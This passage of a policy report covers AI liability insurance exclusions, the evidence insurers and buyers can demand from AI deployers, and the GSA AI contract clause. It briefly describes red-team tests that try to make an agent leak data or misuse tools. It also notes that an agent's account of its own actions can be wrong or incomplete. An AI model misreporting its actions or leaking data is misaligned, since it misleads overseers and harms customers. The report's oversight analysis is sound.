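Nobody has published a count of policies that contain the new exclusions. The best figures are for requests to state regulators for permission to use them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors.

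A record in force means that the insurer may use the form in that state. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Chubb, Travelers and AIG among the large insurers that had filed by April. Its title overstates the evidence, because one record could apply to thousands of policies or to none. AIG told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions "at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*.

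Regulators have rarely objected to insurers' endorsement and exclusion filings. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that regulators approved over 41% of filings up to late April and refused less than 1%, with vague definitions among the reasons for refusal. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a press report that states had approved more than 80% of requests. The 41% figure may be lower because it includes requests that were still pending.

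Phillips (2026) notes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that more than 60 insurance groups had filed AI exclusions by November, though not all had used them. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that the broker Gallagher has seen these exclusions start to appear in general liability policies. But in September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI. A deployer therefore has to read its own policies, including the forms attached at the last renewal.

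### Unpriced risk and disputed claims

Insurers have a reasonable case for the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk for the premium it collects, and that without exclusions some underwriters might refuse to cover the customer at all. Lyons describes a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole defective batch and lead to thousands of identical claims.

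John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He also described claims so far as very limited (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that much AI risk is an existing risk in a new form, and that AI will be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in insurers offering more of it.

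Studer's point about causes is still a good one. Suppose the claims assistant drafts an email and attaches the wrong customer's medical letter, and an employee approves it without looking. The loss arises partly from AI and partly from an ordinary human mistake. According to Rosanes, whether the CG 40 47 exclusion applies depends on the connection to AI, however small AI's share of the work. Phillips objects that an insurer could use such wording to refuse a claim for a loss caused mainly by human error. He also objects to policies that don't mention AI, because they leave both sides to argue after a loss about what the policy means. In July, Insurance Journal reported that no leading court case had yet settled how to read the exclusions.

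The logs that prove who approved the email would also prove that the assistant drafted it, which could help the insurer refuse the claim. A company with a broad exclusion in its policy therefore has a financial reason to keep worse logs.

### Cover written for AI

If one policy excludes AI, another won't necessarily cover it. Cyber policies usually cover security breaches, but an AI system can do damage without one. Captive International's *Lockton Re warns that AI is reshaping insured risks* describes a customer service chatbot that promises warranties the company never offered. No one hacked the system, so the loss may fall outside both cyber and liability cover. The scenario comes from a report written with Armilla, which sells AI insurance.

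Specialist policies explicitly cover such losses. Big I describes one from Testudo, a start-up that planned to sell through the Lloyd's of London market from late 2025. The policy would cover financial loss from AI errors, defamation, injury, property damage and the unintended disclosure of protected information. The insurance company's confidentiality rule is meant to prevent such disclosure. The company would need to check whether it qualified, because Testudo welcomed businesses that use a supplier's chatbot but planned to refuse those that customise a general model into an application for sale.

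Testudo asked for little evidence and promised no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Other products require more evidence. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviews Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters. She describes policies that tie cover to measurable performance failures, and others that use benchmarks, technical evaluations and certificates to tell good risks from bad. She warns that specialist cover tends to be narrow, with low limits.

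Suppose a policy pays out if the assistant settles fewer than 95% of claims correctly. The company and the insurer must first make that condition auditable in Zhao's sense, and agree on who grades the results and what happens after the assistant is updated.

There is no standard application form yet. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to write one. They recommend that underwriters ask about safeguards and governance, require evaluations and red-team exercises, and use the scores when setting the price. They also suggest that insurers require a structured report on the causes before settling a major claim. These are proposals, and they come from a group led by a firm that would benefit from them.

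| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the assistant's payments? | The written payment policy | A live attempt to pay £500.01, and November's bank statement matched to approvals |
| Does human approval catch mistakes? | The number of emails staff approved | The share of planted errors that staff caught |
| How long could a fault continue? | A description of the stop button | Times from the last stop drill |
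| Would other customers have the same fault? | "We use a leading model" | The provider, the model version and a tested plan for working without it |
| Could you reconstruct an incident? | A signed log | Records from a second writer, and how long the company keeps them |

A gate is particularly useful to an underwriter because it can cap a loss even when there is no claims history. If the gate limited the assistant's payments to a total of £20,000 a day, a fault that lasted two days could cost at most £40,000 in wrong payments, provided every payment passed through the gate. The confidentiality rule has no similar cap.

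Insurers may give less credit for human approval than they used to. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports that the broker Lockton warned in November 2026 that transactions made by agents could lead insurers to change their underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. In the example, if staff normally catch 70% of faulty emails but only 30% when a flood multiplies their workload, the share that gets through rises from 30% to 70%. The number of faulty emails would also rise, so a premium based on a quiet month would be far too low.

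### Three certificates

An underwriter without the time or skill to examine a system can rely on someone else's examination. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider which standards an applicant's auditors used, and treat some standards as a possible minimum. Three documents often come up, and they differ considerably in what they cover.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2, type 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
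| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | Controls over a service, such as access and changes | Safeguards and behaviour of an AI agent |
| Examiner | A certification body | An independent accounting firm | An accredited auditor, with technical testers |
| Frequency | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Usually yearly, covering a period of 3 to 12 months | Yearly certificate, with tests at least every quarter |
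| Does the examiner test the running system? | No | Its controls, by sampling, but not the model's replies | Yes |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023. Auditors assessing an organisation against it read the organisation's documents, then interview staff and inspect records to see whether people follow those documents. At the insurance company, they might check that the assistant had a named owner, that somebody had assessed its risks to customers, and that staff had followed up the £640 payment that bypassed the gate in November.

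The auditors would not send the assistant any messages. The company could hold a valid certificate even if the assistant disclosed a neighbour's information in 4% of the conversations that involve two customers' files, provided the company had a working procedure for finding and reducing such disclosures. The company also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so an underwriter should check that claims handling is among them.

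A SOC 2 report follows criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Every report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality. The confidentiality criteria concern how a company protects and disposes of confidential information, so meeting them does not show that the assistant words its replies safely.

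For the payment limit, the accountants might test 25 of November's 37 payments above £500. A sample taken from the bank statement would have a 68% chance of including the £640 payment that nobody approved, but a sample taken from the gate's log could not include it, because the payment never reached the gate. An underwriter can usually find out which source the accountants used from their report, which describes each test and its result.

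The insurance company is more likely to receive a SOC 2 report from its model provider than to commission one. That report covers the provider's service. It often includes a useful checklist of controls that customers must operate themselves, but it contains no evidence that the insurance company operates them.

AIUC-1, which AIUC published in 2025 for AI agents, comes closest to testing the system itself. It combines a review of safeguards with technical tests, including attempts to make the agent leak data or misuse its tools. For the claims assistant, testers might try to obtain a neighbour's file, which would directly test the confidentiality rule. The tests would have the same weaknesses as any red-team exercise, and they might not cover the £500 limit unless the testers knew about it.

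If the company rewords its prompt every two weeks, it will run six or seven different deployments between quarterly tests. AIUC also has mixed incentives, because sharing in the losses gives it a reason to set a demanding standard, while earning money from certified customers gives it a reason to let many of them pass.

Insurers can't yet know whether certified companies lose less. Suppose a certificate halved the yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1%. An insurer would need about 2,300 policy-years of data on certified customers, and as many on uncertified ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Customers who seek a certificate may also have been more careful to begin with.

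### The comparison with cyber insurance

Supporters of AI insurance expect it to produce better evidence over time. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in) a normal precaution. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare AI insurance with early fire insurance, which rewarded safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC.

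The argument has three premises:

1. Insurers can see which controls a customer has.
2. Those controls predict losses, so insurers can reward them with lower premiums.
3. Claims data accumulate, and insurers learn which controls work.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses the history of cyber insurance to dispute all three. Cyber insurers mostly learn about controls from long questionnaires, which often miss how a company has set up a safeguard. Better methods exist, but insurers fear that a more demanding assessment would drive customers to competitors. Testudo's promise of no invasive audits suggests that AI insurers face the same pressure.

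An insurer may discover a wrong answer on an application only after a loss. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack, because the customer had overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel it. If an organisation states on its application that a person approves every external email with an attachment, one email sent without approval could put its cover at risk.

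With AI, the first premise holds better for some constraints than for others. An underwriter can take a minute to see a payment gate refuse £500.01, but would need thousands of conversations, and someone qualified to judge them, to learn how often the assistant discloses a neighbour's claim.

Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so customers gain little from better security. Existing cyber controls would be a poor guide to AI losses anyway. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. She classified the incidents herself, and her company sells an alternative. Public reports are also an uneven sample, because a fabricated legal citation is more likely to make the news than a blocked intrusion. But she argues convincingly that controls such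 as multi-factor authentication establish who is acting, and an AI agent can make a bad decision while signed in correctly.

Claims data has also been a poor guide to cyber risk. Companies kept many incidents quiet and attackers changed their methods, so a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers' claims files often didn't record which safeguards a customer had, because the lawyers overseeing investigations feared that the information would be used in court. Schwarcz and Wolff add that people harmed by AI may never find out that it was involved.

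The spread of multi-factor authentication is weaker support for the argument than it first appears, because insurance can make a precaution common without showing how much it helps. Insurers required multi-factor authentication, but Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers often lacked good evidence about which security measures worked best.

Trout and colleagues accept that claims data will lag behind the technology. They would rely more on direct tests of each system, much as some cyber insurers use simulated attacks, and they want insurers to pool incident reports. In their account, the Closed Claims Project used shared records of medical malpractice claims to improve practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. Direct tests would make the disclosure rate in the underwriter's estimate more accurate, and pooled reports could eventually supply the share of disclosures that lead to a claim.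 Both depend on insurers sharing data and on customers accepting more intrusive checks.

Comments published as the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) agree that insurance encourages companies to measure risk and look for effective safeguards, but argue that it probably won't work without liability. A company has little reason to insure against harm it will never have to pay for.

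Exclusions could give deployers a more direct reason to produce evidence. Analysts quoted by Big I expect insurers to write two kinds: blanket exclusions, and exclusions that still allow cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and an auditor can check. The insurance company would then need to negotiate what "auditable" means before signing. Matching payments to approvals might satisfy such a clause for the £500 limit, but the confidentiality rule would need an agreed test, with a pass mark and a date for repeating it.

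## What procurement rules and contracts require

A deployer is usually in the middle of a chain of contracts. The insurance company buys access to a model and needs evidence from the provider, and the customers who buy its model-based services need evidence from the company. Suppose a housing association wants the company's assistant to handle claims from tenants in 4,000 flats, and sends the company a questionnaire before signing. The company can answer some questions from its own records, but for others it can only repeat what the provider has told it.

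### "All agent actions are logged and tamper-proof"

The company gives this answer when the association asks how it records the assistant's work. Nobody can check the answer as it stands, and "tamper-proof" is an overstatement because a hash chain only reveals edits and doesn't prevent them. Answering seven follow-up questions would make the claim nearly auditable.

| Follow-up question | The company's answer | What the association can do next |
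|---|---|---|
| Which assistant and period does "all" cover? | The claims assistant in November 2026, with a list of versions | Reject records from other versions |
| What counts as an action? | Payments, emails, file look-ups and refused requests | Notice that repair bookings are missing |
| Who writes the log, and who can edit it? | The harness writes it, and the team that runs the assistant can edit it | Refuse to rely on the log alone |
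| Who else records the same actions? | The bank, the mail gateway and the claims database | Ask for those records |
| When did you last match the records, and what was missing? | In December, for November's payments; four were missing | Ask for the causes and the fixes |
| Who outside the company holds a fingerprint of the log? | A timestamping service, which receives one every night | Check for later changes |
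| What do your suppliers do that you can't see? | The repair-booking service emails builders from its own servers | Exclude those emails from the claim, or demand receipts |

The fifth answer shows that the original claim of "all" was false. The statement "We logged 1,209 of the 1,213 payments that the assistant and its tools made in November, and have fixed the causes we found" is less flattering but far more useful to a buyer.

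A buyer who scores answers only as yes or no will prefer a bidder that has never checked its log over one that has checked and reported gaps. The association could instead give every bidder the same small test, such as producing the log entries for 59 payments picked at random from a bank statement. If all 59 have entries, the association can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of payments are missing from the log. The test reliably catches only logs with many missing entries. The insurance company's log, which had four gaps, would have passed about 82% of the time.

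### Two drafts of a federal clause

A government can make such demands of many suppliers at once. The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026 it circulated a draft clause, 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). On 17 June it published a narrower version about data in large language models. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compare the two drafts.

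| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental uses |
| Disclosure | Every AI system used, within 30 days of award | Every model used or made available and the firms behind it, within 120 days of starting work if the contract sets no date |
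| Testing | The government may test the live system at any time with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but it must reveal the benchmarks if it penalises a contractor for bias |
| Records | Summaries of the steps from input to output; incident logs kept for 90 days | The same, plus logs that track processing without capturing government data |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of planned changes; seven days' notice after finding one that weakens safeguards or accuracy | The same, plus immediate notice of emergency changes |
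| Providers | The contractor answers for its providers' compliance | The contractor passes duties on to its providers or collects signed statements from them |

The testing rule could produce the best evidence. In the March text, the government tests the system as the contractor has configured it for government users, so the results cover the prompt and documents as well as the model. The test questions are secret, which stops a contractor from tuning the system to them. But a contractor who fails may be unable to reproduce or dispute the result. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association of software companies, wants GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead. GSA could keep the questions secret and still publish the marking rules and the pass mark.

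The rules on records are weaker. The March draft requires the AI system to summarise its own steps, including its choice of model and the sources it retrieved. Like any agent's account of its own actions, this summary can be wrong or incomplete. The draft also requires tools that let the government keep its own records of processing. These could provide an independent record, provided they don't take their data from the harness.

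The logs described in the June draft would be enough to check a payment limit but not a confidentiality rule. An agency with a confidentiality rule would have to keep the text of the messages where the contractor's staff can't read it.

The March draft also barred a system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or provider's own policies. That could conflict with a deployer's constraints, many of which are instructions to refuse. Letson and colleagues read the June draft as keeping this ban, but Pullin and colleagues read it as dropping it. A contractor should check its own contract before promising that its system will refuse any request.

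### What industry objected to and what GSA adopted

According to Pullin and colleagues, critics of the March draft objected to its broad scope, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited licence it gave the government. The June draft softened all three, but Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried that it might exclude open-source AI.

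The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, reviewed the June draft paragraph by paragraph in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It objected that the draft required models to be truthful, which no current model can guarantee in every answer. It also objected to having to report any known breach of the clause within 72 hours, however trivial.

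GSA has since adopted a revised clause through a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives the effective date as 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use the clause earlier and could add it to existing contracts. A formal rule, with another round of public comment, is still to come. GSA also planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

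The adopted clause applies only when the government is buying AI, and normally not when a contractor uses AI internally. The contractor must report a breach within 72 hours, but only if it is material. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order's value. The government can suspend use of the model at any time.

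Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. The previous requirement applied to the model's results, and no contractor could meet it. A contractor can meet the new one with records of its work, even if the model often gets facts wrong. The government kept its right to run its own tests, so an agency can still measure the error rate.

### Promises that only the provider can verify

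Most contractors don't build the models they sell. The Business Software Alliance objects that contractors can't bind a model's developer to a customer's requirements, and that most of the June draft's duties concerned things only developers control. The Coalition adds that the large providers sell on standard terms they don't negotiate, and don't sign separate statements for each customer's contract. A contractor could therefore promise an agency something the contractor can't check.

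Suppose a contractor sells an agency a chatbot built on another company's model, and the model's provider weakens a safety filter without announcing it. Both drafts require the contractor to report such a change within seven days of identifying it. If the contractor never tests the model, it won't identify the change and the seven days won't begin. Testing every week would give it more changes to report. A buyer should therefore specify how often the contractor must test, as well as how quickly it must report.

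Signed statements don't solve the problem either. Suppose the provider assures a software firm that its filter is unchanged, the software firm assures the contractor, and the contractor assures the agency. Three firms have signed, but only the provider has looked at the filter. Each handover can also introduce errors. If each statement is accurate 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are accurate only about 86% of the time.

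The adopted clause reduces the contractor's difficulty but does not remove it. The contractor must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and it shows compliance through contract terms, signed statements and records of its checks. The duties pass only to firms that handle government data, which seem to include a provider that runs its model behind an interface. They do not pass to a developer whose published weights the contractor runs on its own servers. This answers one objection from PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, which had called the June draft's duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

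The Coalition proposed that contractors be allowed to rely on documents that providers already publish, such as SOC 2 reports, and that GSA excuse a contractor whose provider refuses to cooperate. Using published documents would be cheap, but a SOC 2 report contains no test of the model's replies. The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the model companies and publish a list of those it accepts. This is the better idea because the promises would come from the firms that can verify them, and GSA has more bargaining power than a small contractor.

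The Business Software Alliance would limit the clause to model developers. That goes too far, because the contractor writes the prompt, chooses the documents and sets the permissions, and a mistake in any of these can cause a chatbot to leak one citizen's file to another.

A contract can instead give each firm the promises it is able to check.

| What the customer wants | Who can verify it | What the contractor can promise |
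|---|---|---|
| The model stays the same | The provider | To put fixed questions to it every week and report any differences |
| Nobody at the provider reads the data | The provider and its auditor | To pass on the provider's written terms and send only the data the task needs |
| The answers are accurate | Whoever runs an agreed test | To report the error rate and the test cases |
| The log contains every payment | The contractor, using the bank's records | To match the two every month and report the gaps |

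In the first row, the contractor promises to run a test but doesn't promise a particular result. This is less than the customer asked for, but the customer can check whether the contractor ran it.

### Who produces the evidence and who checks it

The GSA clause is one of several federal rules on buying AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, has issued three memoranda. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers agencies' own use of AI. For *high-impact* uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. As a deployer, the agency needs facts about a model it didn't build, so the June draft of the GSA clause required contractors to supply information for the impact assessment.

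M-25-22, issued on the same day, covers purchasing and tells agencies to write terms on data, testing and monitoring into their contracts. M-26-04, from December 2025, implements an executive order on political bias in language models. It sets out the documents an agency should obtain from a vendor and tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical details such as model weights.

| Rule or agreement | Who produces evidence | Main evidence | Who checks it |
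|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The agency using the system | Tests, impact assessment, monitoring | The agency itself, including a reviewer who didn't develop the system |
| M-25-22 | The vendor, under its contract | Whatever the contract specifies | The agency that buys |
| M-26-04 | The vendor | Usage policy, system card or similar summary, user guidance, a way to report bad answers | The agency that buys |
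| GSA clause | The contractor and its subcontractors | Contract terms, signed statements, notices of changes | The contracting officer, with the government's own tests |
| NIST's agreement with GSA | NIST's AI centre, in support of GSA | Evaluations at the purchasing stage | GSA and the agencies that use the results |

In most rows, the buyer does the checking, and a contracting officer may have no training in reading evaluations. The arrangement in the last row offers some help. NIST has announced a memorandum of understanding under which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation will support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models from several companies. A specialist centre can test a model once for many agencies, and can probably get better access than a single contractor could. But its results will be about the models on the platform, so each agency still has to test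 its own deployment.

### Model clauses in Europe and questions in Britain

Public buyers in the EU can use model contract clauses, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. Both are voluntary and leave matters such as price and liability to the main contract. The full version follows the AI Act closely and requires the supplier to provide documentation, automatic logs and means of human oversight, to help the buyer explain individual decisions, and to cooperate with audits.

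These clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties. A city that buys software to rank applications for social housing can require logs and oversight by contract now, without waiting for December 2027. If the contract allows it, the city can also enforce these requirements itself by withholding payment. The audit right is better suited to claims about past events, because an auditor can check last month's records, while GSA's right to test is better suited to claims about how the system behaves now. A buyer with enough bargaining power should ask for both.

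The UK government's procurement note PPN 017, from February 2025, is much less demanding. It gives public buyers optional questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether the service will include AI. Buyers don't score the answers about how the tender was written. Buyers can use the answers to decide what to look into further, but a truthful "yes" isn't evidence that the system stays within any constraint.

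### Secrets, cost and small suppliers

Suppliers have good reasons to resist some of these demands. A system's prompt may contain years of work, and a red-team report may contain attacks that still succeed. Letson and colleagues note that the June draft let contractors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. Much of a deployer's best evidence reveals none of these. The housing association can learn how many payments were missing from the log without seeing the prompt. If it wants to see the bank statement, the company has to protect its other customers, so an auditor might compare the statement with the log and report only the counts and discrepancies.

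Cost is the more serious objection. The Coalition pointed out that a contractor whose staff use AI as an everyday office tool might have to log every use, which it called unworkable. PSC asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. An evaluation costs about the same whatever the contract is worth, so a £30,000 evaluation would take 15% of a £200,000 contract but 0.3% of a £10 million one. A buyer who demands the same evidence from every bidder may end up with only large suppliers, whatever the quality of their systems.

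The housing association could first ask a small supplier for the strong evidence that takes the least work to produce. Attempting an unapproved payment takes minutes, and matching a month of payments takes perhaps a day or two. It could save the full evaluation for rules about meaning, where simpler checks aren't enough. Several associations could share the cost of one evaluation, as long as the supplier gives them all the same deployment. An association that insists on its own prompt will have to pay for its own tests.
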